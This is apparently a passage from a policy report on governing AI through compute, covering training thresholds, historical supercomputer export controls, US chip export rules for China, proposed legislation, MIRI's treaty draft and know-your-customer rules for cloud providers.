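How long a fixed limit keeps its meaning therefore depends on the danger it is meant to address. It will eventually fail to stop someone from building a model that can help with a biological weapon, because that danger depends on the model's absolute level of ability. A limit meant to keep a rival from gaining a lasting military or scientific lead can stay useful for longer, since a lead depends on the ratio of the two sides' compute, and a tenfold difference can still be significant after years of better algorithms. Pilz, Heim and Brown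 also expect the largest users of compute to reach dangerous abilities first, which would give governments some time to study the danger and prepare defences before the abilities spread.

How long the warning lasts depends partly on how quickly methods spread. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies can keep their best methods and data secret, in which case models with less compute would catch up more slowly. Smaller developers would still catch up eventually if the field shared some of its progress.

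The ratio matters most in research. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). This spending covers both serving customers and running experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of what the experiments contribute:

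software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, a developer with a tenth of its rival's research compute and the same amount of labour, including work by AI, makes progress at about 35% of the rival's speed. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, whereas METR had put its share at 80%. He concludes that this favours rules that restrict research compute. The exponents are rough assumptions, but thresholds for single training runs do have a weakness, because a company could stay below 10²⁶ operations in every run and still use billions of dollars' worth of chips to find better methods.

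### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried to maintain a fixed compute limit before. It restricted exports of supercomputers because other countries could use them to design nuclear weapons and break codes. The law measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP, MTOPS gave more weight to operations on longer numbers. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two thirds.

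*Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study of these controls by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, proposed a test for any threshold. The threshold has to be higher than the performance of computers that the government can't control, either because too many companies sell them or because they are small and cheap enough for buyers to get them anyway. It also has to be lower than the performance that important military applications need. If the computers that can't be controlled become more powerful than those applications need, no threshold can meet both conditions.

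The first limit rose quickly as ordinary processors improved. For civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India, the government set it at 7,000 MTOPS in 1996. It raised the limit to 12,300 in 1999, to 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, to 85,000 in 2001 and to 190,000 in 2002. The limit increased 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. With each change, people argued about whether the government was giving up a useful control or recognising that the control no longer worked.

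By 2000 even a games console could fall under export controls. Japan's trade ministry decided that year that the PlayStation 2 needed an export permit because its graphics hardware was powerful enough to have military uses, possibly including missile guidance. Sony still launched it around the world that year and eventually sold more than 150 million. The console was an extreme case, since hardware fast enough for one part of a weapon isn't necessarily a substitute for a supercomputer. But officials could hardly keep track of a consumer product sold in such large numbers.

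Buyers could also connect many small computers. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, called the controls ineffective, partly because they couldn't stop other countries from doing this. Ten years later the US Air Force Research Laboratory built a supercomputer out of 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles.

For AI, gaming cards set the level of computing power that governments can't easily control. Ninety-six RTX 4090s, which cost about $150,000 at launch prices, have the same peak 16-bit speed as the 16 H100s in the proposed treaty. They would be a poor substitute for the H100s when training one large model, but not when running many copies of a small one.

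The amount of compute that matters is harder to pin down for AI than it was for supercomputers, because it falls as algorithms improve. The range in which a threshold can work is therefore shrinking from both ends. It has already disappeared for running today's small open-weight models, but it is still wide for training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which would take 3,250 H100s or 19,500 RTX 4090s.

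Controls on new AI chips have a better chance of working than controls on fast computers did in the 1990s, because far fewer companies can make leading AI chips now than could make a fast computer then. This advantage shrinks once a gaming card is fast enough for the work in question, unless governments are willing to control gaming cards too.

### How low the floor could go

Today's models show how much compute current methods need, but better methods could need far less. Some researchers use the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence, to estimate how much compute is needed.

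In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Joe Carlsmith estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain. One of his methods starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Neurons fire about once a second or less on average, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith assumed that reproducing the effect of each signal would take 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

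Carlsmith also calculated an upper bound from energy. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at body temperature. Considering all his methods, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, and unlikely that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

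An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 could match a human brain if it ran the right software, and the treaty's limit would allow sixteen. His estimate covers only the compute needed to run that software, not to create it, and he stressed that finding it might be extremely hard.

A crude estimate of the compute needed for training is the amount a human brain uses while growing up. Twenty years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s comes to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take sixteen H100s about three years, or 758 of them 24 days. Yet Llama 3 70B took ten times as much compute and is much worse than an adult at many things. Either the estimate is too low or, more likely, current training methods are much less efficient than human learning. The estimate also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that developed the structure of a baby's brain.

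Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that an AI may use computation so differently from a brain that comparing the amounts they use is close to meaningless. He expects that a good enough algorithm could work with far less hardware than developers use now.

In a 2023 article for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on training compute that would move down as algorithms improved. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They argue that the limit should be low because nobody knows where the danger begins.

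The usual reply is that knowing an algorithm may exist doesn't help much in predicting when anyone will find it. Nobody has shown that a dangerous general AI could be trained on eight GPUs, and a rule strict enough to exclude every unknown algorithm might have to cover home computers. Supporters of very low limits can answer that the harm would be irreversible, so they shouldn't have to wait for a demonstration. The two sides disagree about probabilities and about who should bear the burden of proof, and more precise estimates of the brain's computing power won't settle the disagreement.

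Gundlach and colleagues argue that researchers often need large amounts of compute to find new algorithms, because a method that helps only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, is less encouraging for supporters of caps. Barnett listed 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 and estimated the hardware that their inventors had used. By his estimates, about half of the improvements would have been possible with no more than eight H100s.

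The two findings are compatible, since the half of the improvements that needed more hardware may include the most valuable ones. They suggest that a strict cap would slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. For this reason, MIRI's treaty restricts some research as well as compute.

Other proposals accept less complete control. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that malicious users could still get small amounts of unregistered compute under an international agreement. They think governments could govern the most powerful models anyway, and that thresholds should be monitored and renegotiated over time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more worried that countries could do a large training run by combining several sites of around 5,000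 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. The amount of compute under monitoring would also have to grow as algorithms improve.

### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against training thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models regularly beat larger, older ones, and developers can improve a finished model with little or no additional training compute by giving it better examples, access to software tools or more time to work on each answer. Scaling laws are also a poor guide to which new abilities a model will have.

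She also pointed out that the count itself is ambiguous. When a company distils a large model into a small one, regulators have to decide whether the large model's compute counts towards the small one. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 falls far below every training threshold in the table if regulators count only the distillation. If they also count the training of R1 and the original Qwen model, the total is about 7 × 10²⁴, just under the EU's upper limit.

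Hooker instead proposed a threshold that moves with the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk. A moving threshold would partly solve the problem for a law aimed at the leading companies. But it could rise over time and so exempt models that are still as dangerous as when it covered them.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look from regulators. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and an outsider can check it from the number of chips and the time they run. It is easy to calculate, and more compute generally makes models more capable. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should then decide what safeguards a model needs by testing the model itself.

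Kaplan's disclosure is a problem for a threshold of 10²⁶, which misses some of the models that regulators most want to examine. It's a smaller problem for a threshold of 10²⁵. The EU can also change its threshold without passing a new law, and can classify a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds. A low threshold is reasonable if crossing it means only a notification and some tests. It's much harder to justify if the duties are expensive, which is the main concern of critics like Sacks.

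Regulators could measure results instead of compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and cross each limit only once they were better able to understand and monitor their models. A better algorithm would bring a company closer to such a limit even if it used no more compute. Kaplan replied that this could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't capture and which has its own risks. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with evidence of whether those models can evade monitoring and how much of the company's AI research they do, and give outside evaluators access to check.

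All of this requires access to the developer. A chip seller can't measure the loss of a model that doesn't exist yet, and a government that refuses inspections won't submit its models for testing. Chip limits are useful in those cases because they work earlier and need less cooperation. But Heim and Koessler's defence of a first filter doesn't apply to chip limits. It works for reporting thresholds because regulators can still find a model that the threshold missed through other tests and add it to the list. When a chip limit is too high, the buyer already has the hardware, which becomes more useful with each improvement in algorithms.

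## Restricting who may buy chips

Governments and researchers have tried or proposed six main ways to limit who can buy AI chips. They differ in who loses access and in whether an export agency, a legislature or an international body decides. Real rules often combine several.

| Form | How it works | Example | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by country | The government refuses nearly all sales to some countries | US controls on China since 2022 | In force, with exceptions |
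| Quota | Each country or product has a maximum | AI Diffusion Rule; volume limit on the H200 | Diffusion Rule rescinded; H200 limit in force |
| Priority for domestic buyers | Sellers must serve customers at home first | GAIN AI Act | Dropped in 2025 |
| Sale with conditions and a fee | The seller meets certain terms and the government takes a share | H200 sales to China | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
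| Legislative veto | Lawmakers can block individual licences | AI Overwatch Act | In the House's defence bill |
| Worldwide cap or registry | Anyone with more than a few chips must accept monitoring | Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Proposal only |

### Bans by country

The US controls of October 2022, usually called a ban, legally only require a licence, which BIS normally refuses for China. The president can therefore loosen or tighten the policy without asking Congress.

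BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the first controls were meant to keep foreign military and intelligence services from using advanced AI in planning, electronic warfare and mass surveillance. The controls still apply to every buyer in China, because a chip sold to a civilian company can easily be used for military work.

A country ban doesn't affect most of the world's trade, and a seller can begin to comply by checking an address. But chips can still reach the banned country, or its companies, through other countries. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and in 2023 it widened the ban to more countries and to Chinese companies' foreign offices. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS required a licence for AI chips going anywhere in the world.

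### Quotas and the AI Diffusion Rule

The worldwide requirement was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS argued that any export carries some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is a trustworthy company in an allied country. But it also thought that the world would miss many of AI's benefits if foreign companies couldn't get chips, and that American developers might need to build large data centres abroad. Quotas were a compromise between limiting the risk and allowing these uses.

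The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies based in the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely for use in those places. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained under the existing ban. Every other country, including India, Brazil and Poland, had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

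A buyer in a middle-tier country could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using up any of that country's quota. Large cloud companies could apply for a special status with separate limits. An American company with this status could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and had to keep at least half in the United States.

These quotas now look generous, although BIS expected leading developers to need clusters many times larger by the end of the decade. A middle-tier country that gathered its whole quota in one place could have done a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that. A single exempt buyer with 1,700 H100s could have reached 10²⁵ FLOP in under six months. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained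 with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of those Claude models would have been below that threshold. But a quota in TPP covers fewer chips as chips get faster, and the exemption would have covered only about 480 of Nvidia's B300s.

Nvidia and other American companies objected that the rule would drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers. Several governments, some of them NATO members, resented being placed in the middle tier. Supporters thought the quotas would make chips harder to divert and give Washington a way to demand better security from foreign data centres.

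On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. At the same time, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export law, which can cover foreign products made with American technology.

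The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for the eighteen months it took to replace it. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out that a decision not to enforce a rule does not repeal it. The rule had moved some of the 2023 licence requirements to a different part of the regulations, so the decision not to enforce it made it unclear whether exporters still needed a licence to sell chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Singapore. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that they did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says this resolved an ambiguity created by the rollback. In November 2026, BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule and introduced licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion and for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

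### The H20, the H200 and selling on conditions

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the 2023 thresholds, but in April 2025 the US government told the company it needed a licence to export the chip to China. This amounted to a ban, which lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump said the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

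By then the Chinese government was discouraging the purchases. Its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible "back doors" in the H20, and Nvidia denied there were any. Officials also urged companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia sold very few H20s after the American ban ended.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received a 25% share. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the main export control law forbids fees for licence applications, so the government chose to collect the money through an import tariff. Nvidia has the H200 made in Taiwan, but BIS will consider a licence for China only if the chip is tested in an American laboratory and then shipped from the United States. The chip therefore incurs a 25% tariff when it enters the United States on its way to China.

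An applicant must also certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American customers. The claim about factory capacity is hard to verify because Nvidia's H200 and its newer Blackwell chips are made with versions of the same TSMC production process. A product's shipments to China cannot exceed half of its American shipments. This cap appears to count all past American sales, so it allows more exports of a chip that has already sold well in the United States.

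The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, and the applicant has to list any remote users from China and seven other places. These terms apply only to data centres in China and Macau. If the same company wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence, although American officials could probably inspect a site there more easily than one in China.

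Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the sales in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). He said they would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", meaning that Chinese developers who keep buying American chips will keep writing software for them. The tariff does not improve security. It raises the chips' price, but it gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. If all the chips BIS approved had entered the United States at $25,000 each, the tariff would have raised about $5.5 billion.

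The number of chips approved became public in November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists some of the buyers. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. These four accounted for 31% of the approved chips. All four are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the department added some only after BIS had approved their licences.

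People disagreed about whether this showed careful review. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, noted that officials had approved only about one chip in four. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in all their applications. Nvidia's applications also named two firms that Mast called suspected "smuggling fronts". Nvidia replied that the process had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions.

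Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than BIS approved. In May 2026 the records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped". Nvidia later reported quarterly revenue of $2.4 billion from the H200 and related chips in China. At $25,000 or more each, that would be at most 96,000 chips. The analyst Patrick Moorhead said sales were limited because Beijing had not authorised the imports. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

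### Priority for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer their products to American customers before selling to China. The Senate passed it in October 2025 in that year's defence bill, despite criticism from technology companies that it would restrict competition and weaken innovation (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025)). Congress removed it from the final bill after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). About a month later, the supply certifications for the H200 revived much of the idea.

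A priority rule works like a ban on exports to China when American customers want more chips than Nvidia can make, as has often been the case. When there are enough chips for everyone, it does almost nothing. It is therefore a reasonable way to protect American buyers from shortages but a poor way to control a rival's military AI, because how many chips China can buy depends on American demand that year.

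### Congress and the 2026 defence bill

Three further bills would reduce the president's freedom to decide. The AI Overwatch Act would treat AI chips rather like weapons. Under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress before licensing a sale to China or another country of concern. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution.

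The president can block this veto by rejecting the joint resolution, unless two-thirds of both houses vote to override him. In 2019 Congress voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. The requirement to notify Congress may matter more, since lawmakers learned the details of the H200 licences only months after BIS had granted them.

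The act would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as good, to countries of concern. Senators shortened the ban from two years to 18 months during the summer, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on the website of Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor. American companies already can't sell Blackwell chips to China, so the ban wouldn't change anything at first, but it would stop a president from lifting the restriction, as Trump did for the H20 and H200. If the act became law in December 2026, the ban would last until about June 2028, more than three years after Nvidia began shipping Blackwell.

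The MATCH Act would push allied countries to sell China fewer of the machines that make chips, several of which come from companies in those countries, such as ASML in the Netherlands. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that lawmakers had softened the bill. He said it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that companies can now sell to China. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would make businesses track their chips abroad.

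All three measures are in the annual defence bill that Representative Mike Rogers introduced on 8 December 2026, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), according to The Business Times and Reuters. As of 9 December the House had not voted, though it could do so within the week. The bill then needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so sponsors of other measures try to attach them to it. The bill's prospects look better than GAIN AI's did, because the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has agreed to include the chip measures.

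Much of the recent support for the bills comes from concern about smuggling. US prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped divert chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In early December, lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang denied sharing sensitive information, and China has denied the accusation. Senators from both parties had been pushing for the bills since at least the summer, before the scandal.

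### Proposals for a worldwide cap

All these measures assume that the danger depends on who has the chips. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue instead that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than humans, so such an AI would kill everyone no matter which country built it. If they are right, an American lead over China does not protect anyone, and a limit has to apply to American companies too.

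The proposed limit of eight top GPUs outside monitoring is the number in one standard server. Anyone who bought a second server would have to put the chips where international inspectors could monitor them. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders was about 200 times this limit.

MIRI, where both men work, turned the idea into specific rules in its draft treaty of November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and monitor chip production. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

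The limits are fairly consistent with each other. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need five years to do 10²⁴ FLOP, so someone with an unregistered cluster couldn't easily complete a banned run. But the same cluster could pass 10²² FLOP in less than three weeks, so some training that should be supervised would not be. The ban is very strict by present standards. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which fits on a gaming card, took more than twice the maximum compute to train.

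A sales rule alone couldn't enforce such a treaty, because companies already own about 20 million H100-equivalents. But the world's stock has been more than doubling every year, so most of its capacity is less than a year old. If governments controlled new production, the unregistered chips would soon be a small share of the capacity the world could have had without the controls. They would still be useful for a long time, and better algorithms would make them more useful.

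MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its treaty doesn't exist. Most governments don't share its view of the danger, and a country that believed its rivals were cheating would have a strong reason to leave. Enforcement could also be violent. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Whether that is sensible depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks the data centre is to produce something catastrophic if left alone.

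### How well the restrictions limit supply

The case for chip controls depends on governments being able to restrict supply. They start from a good position, since Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory are all in the United States or places friendly to it. These companies cover several stages of chip production, and a restriction at any one stage affects all the later ones.

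Evidence suggests that the restrictions have had a large effect. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI compared Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Two sites aren't enough to compare the countries' totals, and China may have more of its chips in smaller data centres. But Epoch AI's explanation for the gap applies nationally. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

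Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, has an 8-bit speed of about 1,000 trillion operations per second, according to plans the company published in 2025. Its TPP is therefore around 8,000, half the H200's and a seventh of the B300's. Huawei can't easily make up for this by producing more chips, because SMIC, which manufactures them, has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and the US has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024.

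The gap matters less for running models, which depends more on memory bandwidth. Huawei planned one version of the Ascend 950 with 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, more than the H100 has. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Training on Huawei's chips has been harder. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on an earlier generation of them, failed and gone back to Nvidia. So China can serve good models with its own hardware, but this doesn't show that it could train the next generation of models as fast as American companies.

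Some controlled chips also reach China through smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in the previous year, with 140,000 as its central estimate. If all 140,000 were H100s in one place, they could do four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. But the chips are spread among many buyers, which makes them much less useful for a large run. The wide range also shows how little anyone outside the trade knows about its size.

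The chips that the US approved for China could have mattered more than the smuggled ones. In six months, BIS approved 880,000 chips, with more computing power than Huawei hoped to produce in a year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend processor dies in 2026. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so they would match about 630,000 H200s in TPP. The approved chips would be only about 4% of the world's stock, and Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the whole market, but the comparison with Huawei's production is more relevant for someone worried about China's military AI. Washington can make chips scarce in China, but only if it refuses licences.

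Huang argues that refusing to sell to Chinese buyers is a mistake. He thinks the controls have given Huawei a protected market, and that Chinese engineers who can't buy Nvidia's chips will learn to write software for Huawei's. Huawei can then use the revenue to improve its chips and sell them around the world. DeepSeek's move to Huawei's Ascend chips fits this prediction, particularly since DeepSeek has published the software it uses to run its model on them.

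Supporters of the controls reply that China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014. They also argue that Huawei is short of manufacturing capacity, not customers. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, selling H200s to China won't take many sales from it and will add to China's total supply.

Beijing's behaviour gives some support to both sides. When senators moved to add the three bills to the defence bill in July, China denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Yet it discouraged companies from buying the H20 and was slow to authorise imports of the H200. If it only wanted as much compute as possible, it would have let both chips in. It appears willing to accept less compute now to build its own industry,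 and American permission to sell won't change that.

The supporters' reply is more convincing for the next few years than for the long run, because a guaranteed market helps a chip company improve even if it can't quickly build more factories. If the most important advances in AI are only a few years away, a temporary shortage in China could be well worth it, even with a stronger Huawei later. Huang's argument is much stronger if those advances are decades away.

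The MATCH Act is meant to avoid this trade-off by also slowing the growth of China's chip factories. It would hurt ASML and other toolmakers, for which China is a large market, and it would need their governments' cooperation. Controls on machines are harder to evade by smuggling than controls on chips, because a lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs regular service from its maker.

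## Know-your-customer rules for data centres and cloud providers

A company that can't buy an AI chip may still be able to rent one. The chip stays in a cloud provider's data centre, and the customer sends it programs and data over the internet. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips that US export law stopped them from buying. So even if nobody smuggled chips, the case for chip controls would depend on its fourth premise, that sellers and cloud companies can identify the people who use the chips.

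A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to establish who its customers are, who owns them, and sometimes what they plan to do.

### The banking model

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking. When a company opens an account, an American bank has to identify the company and its "beneficial owners" (the people who ultimately own or control it) and judge how risky the company is. The bank then monitors the account and reports suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime agency.

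*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes know-your-customer duties for cloud companies similar to those for banks, and looks at how the banking rules worked. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, but regulators didn't enforce this from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Some customers avoided being reported by splitting larger sums between days or accounts, a practice called structuring that is now a crime.

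Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies in the United States spent $40.7 billion on know-your-customer checks in 2022. They expected a scheme for computing to be a light burden, because only a few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model.

### Buyers and renters

| Rule or proposal | Who checks | Whom | From what quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences for AI chips | the seller | the buyer and its ultimate parent | one chip | in force |
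| Egan and Heim's scheme, 2023 | cloud providers | any customer | enough compute to train GPT-4 | proposal |
| Cloud identification rule, January 2024 | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | foreign customers | any | never completed |
| Approved data centres, October 2024 | US agencies | a foreign data centre and its customers | any | reworked in 2025 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | chip exporters and foreign data centres | customers from China and other embargoed countries | 12,000,000 TPP | in force |

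BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the duty to check buyers extends to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Operators worried about chips they already had, and BIS said that "bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using and servicing them until further notice, but didn't define the term (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The guidance also didn't stop a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore from renting chips owned by a local company.

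A cloud provider keeps the chips it rents out, while a seller has little control over a chip after shipping it. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, point out that a provider can measure each customer's use from its ordinary bills and can shut off access at any time. They therefore opposed a complete ban on renting to Chinese companies, and thought that under a ban American cloud companies would lose business and China would be pushed to build up its own. If Chinese customers kept renting under supervision, the US government could find out how much compute they used and cut off any that concerned it.

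### Egan and Heim's scheme

The scheme's threshold is a total amount of computation, which a provider can work out from the hours it bills. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed does 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the compute used to train models like GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates this at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 14 million H100-hours. The provider would get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. If it hadn't completed its checks when the customer reached the threshold, it would have to end the customer's access. A customer renting 1,000 H100s continuously would trigger the first warning after about ten months and reach the threshold after 19.

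The provider would record the customer company's registration, directors and tax number. It would also record the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. It would ask in general terms what the compute was for and, if the company planned to sublet it, who else would use it.

Most of this information would stay in the provider's files. The provider would report a customer to the government only if the customer fitted a high-risk profile, such as being on a US sanctions list, having funding it couldn't explain, or wanting far more compute than the leading models need. Egan and Heim add that requiring each customer to be a real legal entity could stop an AI system from renting compute for itself.

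They expected nearly all customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, so few would have reason to dispute the exact number. They also wanted the government to review the number regularly as training became more efficient. The scheme covers training, and they left large-scale use of finished models for later work. This omission matters more now than in 2023, because a customer running thousands of agents may never train anything.

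*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers also help to keep AI systems secure, verify what customers are doing and sometimes enforce the rules against them.

### The 2024 cloud proposal and approved data centres

The rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 set no minimum on the amount of computing a customer rented. It began with President Trump's January 2021 order about foreign hackers who rented American servers, and a hacker may need only one server. The rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, and to keep records of addresses, payment details and the internet addresses from which the customer connected.

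President Biden's AI order of October 2023 would also have required cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department wrote a proper definition of such models, the order counted any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in a very large data centre.

The department took comments until April 2024 but never issued a final rule, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2026, noted that cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers, although both administrations had proposed one. The article mentions Shenzhen University, which used Nvidia A100s and H100s through Amazon's cloud. Reuters, which discovered this in Chinese procurement documents, put the university's spending at 200,000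 yuan (about $28,000), enough to rent one H100 for roughly a year at $3 an hour. The 2024 proposal would have covered an account that small, but Egan and Heim's scheme would not, because the account falls below its threshold.

In October 2024 BIS tried approving whole data centres in advance, so that a foreign operator that passed the review could receive AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment. An applicant's disclosures had to include its current and potential customers, its dealings with companies on US sanctions lists, its security plans and how much compute each kind of use would need (Federal Register, 2024). The operator's government had to give the United States assurances about how the technology would be used, and the operator had to accept inspections by American officials. Data centres in China and other embargoed countries couldn't apply.

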